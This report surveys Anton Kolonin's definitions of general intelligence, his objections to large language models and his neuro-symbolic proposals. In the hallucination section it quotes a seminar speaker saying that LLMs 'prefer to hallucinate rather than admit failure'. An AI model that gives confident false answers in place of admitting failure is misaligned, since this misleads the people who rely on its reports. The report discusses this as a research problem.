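# Anton Kolonin's Russian-language writing and talks on AGI and large language models

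## Kolonin's Russian-language record and his definition of general intelligence

Anton Kolonin is a software developer and researcher in Novosibirsk who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to learn and pursue many kinds of goals in many environments. He holds a Russian candidate's degree in technical sciences, roughly a PhD, and has taught at Novosibirsk State University. He founded Aigents, an open-source project that builds personal software agents for ordinary internet users. He is an architect at SingularityNET, an open-source platform for AI applications headed by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel. *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (Kolonin and Krykov, 2026) still lists the university, Aigents and SingularityNET as his affiliations.

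Since 2018 he has also written and spoken about the field for Russian audiences, including many people outside it. Much of what he tells them depends on what he thinks a machine must do to count as generally intelligent. This definition is the main reason he has a low opinion of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and prefers other designs.

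### Where he addresses Russian readers

The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow policy institute, has published the longest run of Kolonin's writing, with his reviews in both Russian and English. The first piece was his chapter in a working paper by Карелов, Карлюк and colleagues (2018), *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта*, on the international and social consequences of AI. The council printed 350 copies and put the text online. An English version of the chapter appeared as RIAC's *Artificial Intelligence*. The list of his works on RIAC's *Anton Kolonin* page continues with a 2019 article on combining neural networks with logic and four reviews of the state of AI. In the first review, from late 2021, he dwelt on the opacity of large neural networks and on Russia's lag in building them. He surveyed the trends of 2022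 at the end of that year, discussed ChatGPT and GPT-4 in spring 2023, and asked in 2024 what language models still lacked.

He has also spoken at OpenTalks.AI, an annual Russian AI conference. Slides are available from two talks: Kolonin (2020), *От узкого и слабого к сильному и общему*, or "From narrow and weak to strong and general", and Kolonin (2021), *Обоснование нейросимвольной архитектуры общего искусственного интеллекта на примере обучения с подкреплением*, which argues for a design that joins neural networks to symbolic rules. Both talks have Russian titles but English slides, so the exact wording of his definition from those years is in English.

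The AGI Russia community has groups on Telegram and Facebook. According to *AGI groups and workshops in Russian*, a 2020 post on the blogging site Steemit, the community began weekly online seminars that year. A typical session had a talk of an hour or more, followed by up to an hour of discussion. The post announced a joint session with Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, for 17 September, with Kolonin as moderator. Albert Efimoff of Sberbank was to speak on a "post-Turing" methodology for robotics, three of his colleagues on how to measure progress towards AGI, and Sergey Markov on how to tell that AGI was one large engineering project away. In late 2021 Kolonin reported that the weekly seminars were still running, and in 2023 he drew on that year's discussions for his review.

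Searches by Kolonin's name and subjects found no posts of his on Habr, the site where Russian-speaking programmers publish technical articles, though some may exist. Kolonin's (2024) workshop invitation to a Russian-language mailing list, *Приглашаем на воркшоп в рамках конференции AGI-2024*, has more than a dozen links to his public channels under his signature, including Medium, YouTube, VK and Dzen, but none to Habr. The account of his views therefore relies on the council's texts, the slides and his papers.

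### The terms he separated in 2018

Kolonin wrote the 2018 chapter to educate the public, and in it he distinguishes terms that newspapers use interchangeably. Weak, or specialized, AI automates one task, such as playing Go or recognizing faces in camera footage, and cannot take up another until a person reprograms it. He put every system that existed at the time in this class. An autonomous system runs for a long time without an operator. His example is a solar-powered drone that flies for days from the Champs-Élysées to Red Square and picks its own route and charging stops. An adaptive system acquires knowledge that its makers did not put into it. For example, a program built to converse in Russian might encounter speakers of another language, learn that language and start to use it.

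Kolonin describes general AI, which he also calls "strong AI", as adaptive enough to serve in the most varied kinds of activity after suitable training, whether it teaches itself or has an instructor. Human-level AI masters the skills a person can master, in about the time a person needs. Super-human AI learns things that no person could. He gave no examples of these three kinds, and by his account none existed.

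Autonomy is the only term in Kolonin's scheme that does not describe how adaptable a system is, since the solar drone could cross Europe without learning anything its makers had not foreseen. "General" and "human-level" are therefore different claims. A machine that could learn any trade but needed two centuries to learn each one would be general in Kolonin's sense but far below human level.

Dmitry Sheftelovich, a specialist in autonomous systems at the Technical University of Dortmund, used the words differently in another chapter of the booklet by Карелов and colleagues. He wrote that strong AI should ideally be able to do at least what an adult human can. He also noticed that such standards of performance can shift. At the start of 2016, he wrote, people thought that Go required strong AI, but after the program AlphaGo beat a champion that March, Go became a problem for weak AI.

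### How the definition changed

From 2020 on, Kolonin worked with a formula about goals, and he altered it several times.

| Version | Core of the definition | Limited resources | Risk | Learning or adaptation | Whom he credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 chapter | Adaptability high enough for very varied activities | No | No | Yes | No one |
| 2020 talk | Complex goals in different complex environments | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Goertzel, Pei Wang "et al." |
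| 2021 talk | The same | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Goertzel, Wang, Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter |
| 2022 review | Complex goals in complex environments | Yes | No | Not stated | Goertzel, Wang, Legg, Hutter |
| 2024 review | The same, by adapting and learning new behaviours | Yes | No | Yes | Goertzel, Legg, Wang, Peter Voss |
| 2026 paper | Optimal decisions over an agent's needs | Yes, as one goal among others | Yes | Yes | Two earlier works |

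In 2020, Kolonin worded his definition of general intelligence as "reaching complex goals in different complex environments, using limited resources and minimizing risks". He applied it to animals and to his own Aigents software. For an animal, the goals are food and reproduction, the environment is nature, the resources are physical, and the risk is death. For Aigents, the goal is information, the environment is the web, the resources are processor time and memory, and the risk is a ban. The slide illustrates a ban with the error messages a website returns to a program that requests too many pages.

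The formula fits both a mouse and a web agent, which is a strength but also a difficulty. A program that gathers news without getting blocked is not what people mean by AGI. The definition can exclude it only through the words "complex" and "different", and Kolonin gave no measure of either. He seems to have seen the problem, because in 2021 he asked his audience for the simplest natural system that could meet the requirement, and offered a single-celled organism, a simple nervous system and a complex one as candidates. If a single cell is even a candidate, the definition describes a quantity that living things have to varying degrees, not a threshold that a machine might one day cross.

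In 2021 Kolonin also credited the definition to Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Hutter, a theorist of machine learning. But their 2007 measure of universal intelligence adds up the reward an agent can earn across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones, and has no term for energy or computing resources. The clause about resources owes much more to Wang, who has long defined intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, and who built a reasoning system, NARS, on that principle. Kolonin was more exact in 2022, when he called the formula a generalization from the separate definitions of Goertzel, Wang, Legg and Hutter. That version omits risk, and he did not explain why.

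In 2024 Kolonin restored an old requirement, adaptation, to his definition of AGI. AGI now had to reach complex goals under resource constraints by adjusting to changes in its environments and by learning new behaviour in new ones. He now credited Voss, an entrepreneur in the field, and no longer credited Hutter. Adaptability had been his whole definition in 2018, and a year before ChatGPT appeared he was already complaining that the largest neural networks could not adjust to new conditions unless people tuned them by hand. The record therefore does not support the suspicion that he added the requirement to exclude ChatGPT, which had come out since the previous version of his definition and is trained before release.

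The same review restates the definition as an optimization problem. A system receives many inputs and controls many outputs, any of which may change arbitrarily. The parameters include the time and energy it spends, and it must keep both as low as it can while solving whatever problem it faces. Kolonin wrote no equation for this, which matters because a problem with several things to optimize generally has no single best answer. Suppose one machine solves a problem in an hour using ten kilowatt-hours, and another takes ten hours but uses only one. Neither solution is better until somebody decides how much energy saving an hour is worth, and the 2024 version doesn't specify this.

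The 2026 paper can be read as an attempt to supply it. Kolonin and Krykov start from the old formula and reason that a limit on resources can count as one sub-goal within a larger composite goal. Intelligence then reduces to optimizing many parameters at once, and its level depends on how many parameters the environment and the goals have and how complex their structure is. They then add the agent's needs. Unlike a goal, which is finished once the agent reaches it, a need such as hunger keeps coming back, and at any moment some needs are more pressing than others. The paper defines AGI as a system that makes the best decisions it can about its own needs under uncertainty, succeeding as much as possible while minimizing danger to its existence and wasted energy. The system weighs these aims using the priorities of its needs and a common unit that the paper calls "survival energy".

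The definition again accounts for risk and allows competing goals to be weighed against each other, but it is harder to apply to a machine with no needs of its own. Under the earlier wording, the source of a goal did not matter, so such a machine could qualify by pursuing its user's goals. Kolonin and Krykov could reply with their claim that any goal can be expressed as a combination of needs, but for a machine without a body or a life to preserve, this looks more like a way of describing the machine than a discovery about it. They also write of an AGI "equal to or superior to human intelligence", which combines two things that Kolonin had kept separate in 2018.

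### The definition against a standard of performance

Most people who argue about AGI mean something simpler by the term. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, IBM's Bergmann and Downie (2024) define it as the stage at which a system can "match or exceed the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task", though they add that researchers have reached no consensus. The levels of AGI that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 similarly grade a system by how well it performs compared with people and over how wide a range of tasks.

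A system could match experts in every field in which it is tested, yet use as much electricity as a small town and learn nothing after its training. It would be AGI by Bergmann and Downie's standard, which considers neither electricity use nor further learning, but not by Kolonin's 2024 definition. Kolonin judged ChatGPT similarly that year.

The two grounds for failing the system are not equally strong. A system that cannot learn new behaviour in a new environment breaks an explicit condition of Kolonin's definition. High energy use does not obviously break one, because every physical machine works under some limit and Kolonin set no maximum. At most, it makes the system rank lower. Oddly, moving the same system to a chip that needed a hundredth of the power would then make it more intelligent by his definition without giving it any new ability.

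Kolonin has a reply in his own experiments. In the work he presented in 2021, a program learned single-player ping-pong either from the positions of the ball and racket or from individual pixels. It learned about equally fast both ways, but with positions it responded much more quickly and used less energy. A score on the game could not distinguish the two versions. Anyone choosing between them for a battery-powered robot would want a measure that could, and Kolonin's definition ranks the version that used positions higher. Whether to call that version "more intelligent" or just "more efficient" is partly a question of terminology.

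A defender of the performance standard can reasonably reply that "any task" presumably includes jobs a person masters only after months of work, and that a system that cannot change would fail at those. The DeepMind researchers also count the ability to learn new skills among the things a general system needs. On this reading, the two definitions nearly agree about adaptation, and the imaginary system passes only if its examiners test only tasks it can do on the first day. Examiners often do this in practice, so Kolonin's explicit clause has some value.

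Conversely, a robot that could learn any trade, but only to the level of a clumsy apprentice, would be general by Kolonin's definition and would fail the performance test in every trade. An employer would be right to prefer the expert system. But someone who had to send a machine into conditions nobody could describe beforehand might well choose the robot, because success on known tasks is weak evidence about unknown ones.

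Kolonin's definition lacks a measure that others could apply. The closest he has come is the "Baby Turing Test", which he described in 2018 and showed again in his 2020 talk. In this test, a system learns a language step by step, as a child does, from "Smile" through "You smile me" to "You should smile at me friendly". The examiner tracks how its vocabulary and grammar grow with the amount of text it has received. The result is a learning curve rather than a final score, which suits the definition well. But the test covers only language and does not account for energy.

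## Why he says large language models are not general intelligence, and what ChatGPT changed

By late 2021 some researchers had begun to think that the largest neural networks might lead to AGI. That November, Alibaba's M6 reached ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. Kolonin allowed that further growth of such models might be the closest anyone had come to AGI, but he called the networks fast and costly associative memory, meaning roughly that they return stored material resembling whatever they receive. He agreed that they beat people on speed and volume in many applications, but said they could not adapt to new conditions unaided or generate new knowledge. For him, generating new knowledge meant noticing phenomena in the environment and connecting them into causal models of the world. He quoted the remark "there is no intelligence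 there" from a participant in a September 2021 workshop with computational linguists from Sberbank and Google.

Kolonin also objected to comparing M6's ten trillion parameters with the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which are about ten times as numerous. He argued that one synapse can work with several neurotransmitters, and that dendrites, the branches that receive signals, process information themselves. These are fair reasons not to equate a parameter with a synapse. But his conclusion that existing networks fall short of the brain by "dozens of orders of magnitude" cannot be right, because two dozen orders of magnitude above ten trillion is 10^37, and a human brain has only about 10^26 atoms.

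A year later he attributed much of the networks' apparent skill to the people using them. Kolonin wrote that an operator tries one wording after another, then picks a single result out of hundreds, much as a fortune-teller stirs coffee grounds until the pattern will convince the client. If the skill comes mostly from this selection, the results should be poor when people take the first answer. His review did not mention ChatGPT, which millions of people were soon using this way.

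### The Turing test and the change of 2023

In Alan Turing's test, a judge chats by text and tries to tell a program from a person. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman formally passed a version of it in 2014, but its developers then disclosed that it was a large decision tree with scripted dialogue that took dozens of person-years to build. Kolonin wrote in spring 2023 that ChatGPT had now passed the test "in all earnestness", because it had learned to converse from text. He pointed to its 100 million users, most of whom, he said, found its answers quite human, and to a verbal IQ score of 155, higher than 99.9% of a reference group of 2,450 people. He now thought it "much more realistic" than a year before that machines would catch up with most humans in cognitive capacity and overtake them.

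Kolonin's conclusion was right, but his evidence didn't fully support it. ChatGPT's users knew that they were talking to a machine, and its training text may have included questions like those on the IQ test. Better evidence came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Their judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program side by side, and took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona.

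Kolonin did not conclude that ChatGPT was AGI, and neither did most of the Russian-speaking developers who answered a poll on the AGI Russia channel. He reported that 3% said GPT equalled AGI, 15% said it was almost AGI but still needed several fundamental improvements, 37% considered it an integral but not critical part of AGI, and 24% called it a dead end. He gave no sample size, and these answers add up to only 79%. The rest may have chosen an option such as "I am no judge", which 19% chose in the community's poll on banning stronger models. People who saw some future for GPT outnumbered those who saw none by more than two to one. Nobody had polled the same group before ChatGPT, so it is unclear how far its opinion had moved. Kolonin's own position was close to that of the 37%, since he suggested combining language models with logical inference.

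### Prediction, new knowledge and goals

Kolonin based the objection he called fundamental on how GPT-4 was trained. The model learned by adjusting its parameters to predict the next word of a text as accurately as possible. He concluded that it was a "perfect approximator" that could only fit itself to its training text, and so was not even a prototype of AGI.

The inference is weak, because a network may have to learn a good deal about the world to predict well. Kenneth Li and colleagues showed this on a small scale in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a network only to predict legal moves from records of Othello games. It formed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match.

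*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) makes a more careful version of Kolonin's argument. It argues that what LLMs learn to predict is structurally mismatched with the underlying states an agent must track in order to plan. Its experiment uses FLUX, a deliberately simple environment in which nothing is hidden. The paper acknowledges that a single environment cannot show that the gap holds elsewhere, and that LLMs may do well at many tasks without an explicit model of the world. Its result is some evidence of a handicap, but not of the impossibility Kolonin had asserted.

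His description of the training has also aged. Developers now commonly follow next-word prediction with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and receives a reward for success. In October 2025 Shen (2025), in *AI revisited (popular survey)*, told the Kolmogorov seminar, a mathematical seminar with roots in Moscow, that AI had obviously gone far beyond the "token predictors" that people had talked about a few years earlier. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model predicts.)

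The clearest evidence against the 2021 judgement is a mathematical proof. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, among points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. An associative memory could not have retrieved the proof, because nobody had written it before. The proof also counts against Kolonin's claim that such networks could not share new knowledge with people.

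He could answer that by new knowledge he meant only causal models that a system builds by observing its surroundings. A proof in geometry is not such a model, and the Erdős result gives little evidence about whether a language model can build one unaided. This reply saves part of his claim, but it also implies that most of mathematics does not count as new knowledge.

Kolonin also objected that chatbots have no goals. He called them "reactive" because they answer a request and then wait for the next. A recent AGI Russia seminar had treated goal-setting as the key missing ingredient. The "reactive" description no longer fits every system. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, discuss groups of LLM-based agents that have persistent memory, share a pool of tools and skills that they can extend, and can act unprompted.

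An agent that acts unprompted may still have no goals of its own, since it can choose its intermediate steps while a person's instruction determines their purpose. But Kolonin's definition at the time required a system only to reach complex goals, not to invent them. Lacking its own goals disqualified a system as AGI only later, when he and Kryukov built the definition around an agent's needs.

### The case he made in 2024

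Kolonin made his fullest case against LLMs in 2024. He conceded that ChatGPT quickly gives the best text response it can within the limits of its training text and the user's prompt. But his definition of general intelligence also requires learning in new environments and working with limited resources. ChatGPT is trained once, at great expense, and the model does not change afterwards. Its short-term memory is the text of the current session, and none of that passes into long-term memory. When it lacks enough training data for a question, it hallucinates, producing text that reads well but is false or unfounded. He also argued that people should not trust it with decisions about health or safety, because nobody can inspect what it has learned.

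Not all of these objections bear on whether ChatGPT is AGI. Kolonin wrote that inspectability "goes beyond the definition of AGI", and he called hallucinations the main obstacle to widespread adoption, which is a practical matter. People also misremember things with great confidence, and no one can read the contents of their brains, yet they are his model of general intelligence. His argument that ChatGPT is not AGI therefore depends on his objections about learning, memory and resources.

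### Learning after training

Kolonin wrote that training ChatGPT takes over a month on a cluster of graphics processors and would take more than 300 years on one. Elsewhere in the article he mentions a month and a half, which implies a cluster of about 2,400 processors. The 300-year figure is about right for GPT-3, the 2020 model from which the first ChatGPT descended. OpenAI put GPT-3's training at roughly 3.14 × 10^23 operations. One processor sustaining 28 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for the hardware of that time, would need about 355 years.

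By 2024 both the hardware and the models had changed. A data-centre processor from 2023 could realistically perform 400 trillion operations a second, and training GPT-3 on one of them would take about 25 years. Training GPT-4, which required about 2 × 10^25 operations by outside estimates, would take almost 1,600 years.

Kolonin made a larger error when he applied the figure to fine-tuning. To fine-tune a model on a large new dataset, he wrote, "we will have to start from scratch", and he repeated the month and a half and the 300 years. But fine-tuning continues from the parameters a model already has. One common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves them unchanged and trains a small correction. If *W* is a grid of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, the method can learn two thin grids, *B* (4,096 × 8) and *A* (8 × 4,096), and the model then uses *W* + *BA*. This requires training 65,536 numbers instead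 of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many.

He made the same mistake about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer further training. In his account, developers reuse the logs of users' sessions in the next full cycle of training, which again takes between a month and 300 years. According to OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the original training took 3,640 units of computing, and the later stages, including the one with human feedback, took about 65, or less than 2% as much. On a cluster that needed a month and a half for the full training, those stages would take under a day.

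His claim that the model is static was better supported. A chatbot's parameters normally don't change when a user corrects it. Training a network on new material can damage abilities it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so developers cannot simply let a model update itself after every conversation.

A model can still learn a lot from its prompt, even a new language, which was Kolonin's own example of adaptation in 2018. In 2024 Google's researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar, a dictionary and some example sentences of Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Without any change to its parameters, the model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Kolonin had already argued that a new prompt changes the responses but "the model is static nonetheless". But his definition concerns the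 behaviour a system can learn, and does not specify where the system must store what it learns.

The better objection is that the model loses the Kalamang lesson when the session ends, which is where Kolonin's point about memory matters. Experience passes gradually from short-term to long-term memory in people, but Kolonin wrote that in LLMs new text overwrites the old once a session exceeds its size limit. This was correct for the model alone, but in 2024 ChatGPT could already save notes about a user from one session to the next. The agents that Najarro and colleagues describe can also keep skills. Such memory is still poorer than human memory, because an agent has to find and reread the right note each time. Someone who practises a skill becomes faster at it and usually better at related tasks, and a file of notes does not guarantee either.

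Researchers are also trying to make models learn from experience by updating their parameters. *MCCE* (2025) cites several systems in which one LLM improves step by step in this way, but argues that a single model soon stops improving. It instead pairs a large, frozen model with a small one that keeps learning as the two search for new molecules. The system as a whole adapts, but the large model, its most capable part, is still static in the way Kolonin described.

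*Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) is closer to his view. It borrows the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between "kind" environments, such as chess, and "wicked" ones, where rules change and feedback is sparse or ambiguous, and argues that LLMs have no way to cope with the wicked kind. In its example, a shopper leaves abruptly after a chatbot recommends some products, and the chatbot cannot tell whether the shopper was dissatisfied, distracted or undecided. But a human shop assistant could not tell from a single departure either. The example does not address whether a person would learn more than the chatbot from a thousand departures, which would be the test.

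Judging by evidence from 2025 and 2026, LLMs are still weak at continual learning, and a classification of AI research from HSE, a Moscow university, still lists lifelong learning among the "elements of AGI". But the claim that LLMs cannot learn anything new without full retraining is false.

### Hallucinations, cost and inspection

When a web search fails, the user at least learns that the information may not exist. Kolonin wrote in 2023 that a chatbot's user cannot tell fact from fantasy, and he gave the example of a bot that described the role of tank units in Alexander the Great's army. He thought such systems were useful to a thoughtful expert but dangerous to an outsider who believes every answer. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) also warns of the danger to people who cannot spot the mistakes, and goes further by requiring that an AGI never hallucinate, a standard no human would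 meet.

The problem has persisted even as LLMs have become much more capable. Shen (2025), in *video*, forwarded a speaker's announcement to the Kolmogorov seminar in September 2025. The speaker said LLMs had progressed from writing text that merely looked reasonable to correctly solving olympiad problems and some research problems, but in many cases still "prefer to hallucinate rather than admit failure". The speaker's solution was to have the model write proofs that a computer can check. This works well in mathematics, but most questions people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way.

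Kolonin also wrote that larger models tend to hallucinate less, but size is only part of the explanation. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of OpenAI's smaller models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The newer model made fewer errors because it guessed far less often, so developers can cut errors considerably by training a model to decline when it is uncertain. An error rate of 26% is still much too high for anyone who needs to rely on the answers.

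Kolonin estimated in 2023 that using a chatbot instead of a web search cost ten times as much. A year later he wrote that running models like ChatGPT took as much energy as cryptocurrency mining. He gave no figures, and the comparison greatly overstated the energy use of ChatGPT itself. OpenAI reported about a billion ChatGPT messages a day in late 2024. Even at three watt-hours each, a high estimate, that comes to around 1.1 terawatt-hours a year, while Bitcoin mining alone used more than 100.

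His argument about what the computing achieves is stronger. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) notes that people can learn from a few examples, whereas LLMs need vast amounts of data to reach human performance on individual tasks. The paper suggests that LLMs store knowledge mainly as a huge collection of special cases, which is close to what Kolonin called "associative memory" in 2021. If so, LLMs are expensive because they learn badly, and cheaper electricity would not change how they learn.

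Kolonin's remaining argument is that experts should be able to read and verify a model's knowledge before using it, because an explanation that arrives after a decision may come too late to save anyone. This matters more now that models act as well as talk. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, calls after-the-fact methods "structurally inadequate" for agents whose actions are irreversible, because they cannot audit or interrupt a computation before it produces an output. This supports Kolonin on safety but has no bearing on whether a system is intelligent. He would probably worry even more about an AGI whose knowledge experts couldn't read than about a chatbot with the same problem.

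### His statements since 2024

As of May 2026, the Russian International Affairs Council listed nothing by him newer than the 2024 article, and searches found no later review of language models. His later research papers mention the subject only briefly. In September 2025 Kolonin and Kryukov wrote, in the Russian version of their paper on the psyche, that intelligence today "exists only in living systems", though they thought it could be created in artificial ones. They compared deep neural networks to reflex and intuition, which they contrasted with deliberate thought.

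The claim about living systems needs evidence, and they gave none. They write in the same paper that the task of intelligence is to find optimal decisions whether or not the system is alive, so a system cannot be ruled out as intelligent simply because it is a machine. The comparison with intuition is also hard to reconcile with models that write out long proofs. In 2024 Kolonin had described "chains of thought", the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, as add-ons intended to improve its logical reasoning. He has not revisited that judgement in light of the proofs such models have since produced.

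In *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback*, Kolonin (2026) repeats two of his complaints, about closed boxes and the need for expensive graphics processors, but applies them to neural networks that learn to play games and control equipment. The paper does not discuss LLMs.

Ben Goertzel, whose definition of AGI Kolonin adapted, called the newer GPT-5 Pro "a remarkable technical achievement" and found it useful for formatting research papers, but did not consider it AGI, according to TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*. Kolonin may well agree, but searches found no comment from him on GPT-5 Pro, the Erdős proof or agents with lasting memory.

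## The architecture he proposes instead

Kolonin wants to keep neural networks but combine them with symbolic AI, which works with explicit concepts and logical rules that people can read. Researchers call this neuro-symbolic integration. *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already recommended combining deep neural networks with symbolic reasoning, although it allowed that the symbolic part might one day be a neural network too.

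### Knowledge that experts can check

Kolonin calls AI "interpretable" if experts can read its knowledge before using it, and only "explainable" if it gives reasons after making a decision. In his 2021 talk, he imagined a user who doubts a neural network's advice. The user learns only that the training led to that advice, and can correct it only by supplying more data. If the user could read the rule behind the advice, they could change it directly.

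A medical example strongly supports Kolonin's approach. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project that had trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One system produced readable rules, including one that said asthma lowered the risk. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. Tests on past records would not have caught the error, because the rule was true in those records. The researchers also had a more accurate neural network, but they decided not to use it on patients because they could not tell what similar mistakes it had learned.

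Kolonin also wanted AGI to need little enough computing power to run on a company's own server, if not on a smartphone. He wrote in 2024 that firms and government agencies should not risk losing access to a foreign cloud service for political reasons, and he expected symbolic methods to need much less computing. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, likewise recommends smaller models and reusable symbolic knowledge over ever more computing power.

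Kolonin prefers to store readable knowledge in a knowledge graph, a structured record of concepts and the relations between them. He treats "knowledge graph" as a new name for an ontology. He described how Palantir, an American data-analysis company, uses such graphs to reduce LLMs' hallucinations by adding labels to the training text, putting relevant pieces of a graph into the prompt, and filtering the answers. But people still built these graphs by hand, and Kolonin knew of no good automatic method. His own contribution is a statistical technique that splits Russian, English or Chinese text into meaningful units, as a first step towards building graphs automatically. Until the later steps work, a system may be very expensive to build even if it is cheap to run. In Cyc, an American project that began in 1984, people spent decades entering common-sense rules by hand without ever producing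 general intelligence.

### Vertical and horizontal integration

In his 2021 review, Kolonin described two ways of combining neural networks with logic. In vertical integration, neural networks process raw sound and video, and a logical system above them handles behaviour and makes decisions. In horizontal integration, a machine can hold the same knowledge as both a network and a set of rules, and convert one into the other. The two systems work independently, compete, and share what they learn.

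His example of horizontal integration is a rule that an animal counts as a horse if it has hooves and a tail and is either brown or both black and white. In the network version, Kolonin gives each input to an "and" a weight of 0.5 and each input to an "or" a weight of 1. If a unit switches on when its inputs add up to at least 1, hooves alone (0.5) will not activate the first "and", but hooves and a tail (0.5 + 0.5) will, and brown alone will activate the "or". People can read the rule off the weights to explain the network, or set the weights from the rule to transfer an expert's knowledge into it.

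The rule is wrong, because it accepts a brown cow and rejects an all-black horse. This makes it a better example than Kolonin may have intended, since anyone who reads the rule can see both errors before the system classifies any animals. To admit the black horse, an expert only has to change "white and black" to "white or black", which in the network means raising two weights from 0.5 to 1.

A real image-recognition network has millions of parameters, and usually no single one represents a tail. Kolonin conceded in the same talk that turning an unreadable representation into a readable one was a challenge. Kolonin and Krykov later proposed that an agent could convert its knowledge between logical rules and neural networks using "tensor logic", a language by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos that can express both. But rewriting a network in another notation does not make it readable,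 because someone must still work out which of its numbers together represent a tail.

### Fast and slow thinking

Kolonin bases the two halves of his design on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's division of human thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. In Kolonin's version, System 1 is a neural network, which learns slowly but answers quickly. System 2 uses logic, and it takes in new information quickly but needs longer to reach a conclusion. The comparison is common in the field and also appears in the survey *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023).

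Kolonin noticed that this seems to contradict his claim that symbolic methods need few resources. He answered that the brain has to build logical thinking out of associative mechanisms, much as an LLM has to write out a chain of thought, while a computer can apply logical rules directly, without first simulating a neural network.

This is plausible for simple questions. A computer can follow five links in a knowledge graph almost instantly, whereas an LLM performs billions of operations for each word. But the answer leaves out the computation needed to find the right chain of reasoning. If ten rules apply at every step, there are ten billion possible chains of ten steps. This favours a hybrid, because neural networks are good at guessing which chains to try, but it also means that logic alone often takes a lot of computation.

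### The design from Sberbank and Novosibirsk

The fullest plan for the logical half came from a joint project of Sberbank and Novosibirsk State University. Kolonin, Kurpatov and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Architecture for Decision-Making Based on Brain Principles Programming*, combined four methods:

- Logical-probabilistic inference learns rules with probabilities and chains them together. If poor nutrition weakens immunity and weak immunity makes infection likelier, it infers that poor nutrition makes infection likelier.
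- Probabilistic formal concepts group similar cases into classes, such as apples and oranges, and record which features matter for each.
- The theory of functional systems, from the Soviet physiologist Pyotr Anokhin, compares the result the system expected with the one it got, and corrects the rules.
- The task-driven approach requires people to state the goal and the test of success in the vocabulary of the field concerned.

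The paper's one example with real data comes from an earlier analysis of 2,784 social-network users by 36 characteristics, which found 21 types of user, including married women living in their home town who put family first. The authors made up the dialogue for their psychotherapy chatbot and called their assistant for project managers "hypothetical". They left full testing on real problems to later work. Kolonin nevertheless told his readers in 2024 that the architecture had "practical applications across several domains", which overstates what the paper had shown.

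Kolonin had been more cautious in 2021. He was proud that a Novosibirsk group had won a prize for the best cognitive architecture at the AGI 2020 conference, but he thought the field was, in practice, roughly where deep neural networks had been 10 to 15 years earlier. Some of his Novosibirsk colleagues have since added LLMs to the design. In *Is Task-Based AI the Missing Link Between Human and Machine Reasoning?*, Goncharov, Vityaev and colleagues (2026) use LLMs to reason about goals and logic-based agents to enforce the constraints.

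### Learning to play ping-pong

Kolonin's own experiments are much simpler. In the ping-pong game from his 2021 talk, the agent plays against a wall, moving its racket left or right or keeping it still. It gets positive feedback for hitting the ball and negative feedback for missing it. The slides list sizes of 2 × 6 and 6 × 8, apparently of the board, with 50 and 1,000 rounds of training.

One sample rule reads "BallY(Top) BallX(Left) RocketX(Left) Happy(False) => Move(Right)". It means that if the ball is at the top left, the racket is on the left and the agent has not just received a reward, the agent should move right. This rule uses the "functional" representation of the game. In the "discrete" representation, the agent sees only which pixels are lit, and a rule begins with something like "Pixel(1,0) Pixel(4,1)".

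An expert could read the functional rule and tell what the agent would do, but would find it hard to check whether that was a good idea. Whether the racket should move right depends on where the ball is heading, which the rule does not include.

Kolonin found that accuracy fell by about 10–15% when the reward came late. He also tried replacing the agent's explicit memories of whole sequences with a rule he calls global feedback. The program ran much faster and lost only a little accuracy. But when he applied global feedback to punishments as well as rewards, accuracy became much worse, and in some cases the agent could not learn at all.

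### Global feedback and Q-learning

Under global feedback, a reward changes the value of every remembered step since the previous reward by the same amount. Q-learning, a standard method, passes the value back one step at a time:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

Q is the value of a step, α sets the speed of learning, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. In an example invented for this report, an agent makes moves A, B and C and then wins a point worth 1. All values start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. If the agent repeats the three moves, the values change as follows.

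| Round | Global feedback: A, B, C | Q-learning: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0.225, 0.75 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.875 |

Global feedback credits the opening move after one round, and Q-learning only after three. This is a real advantage when rewards are rare.

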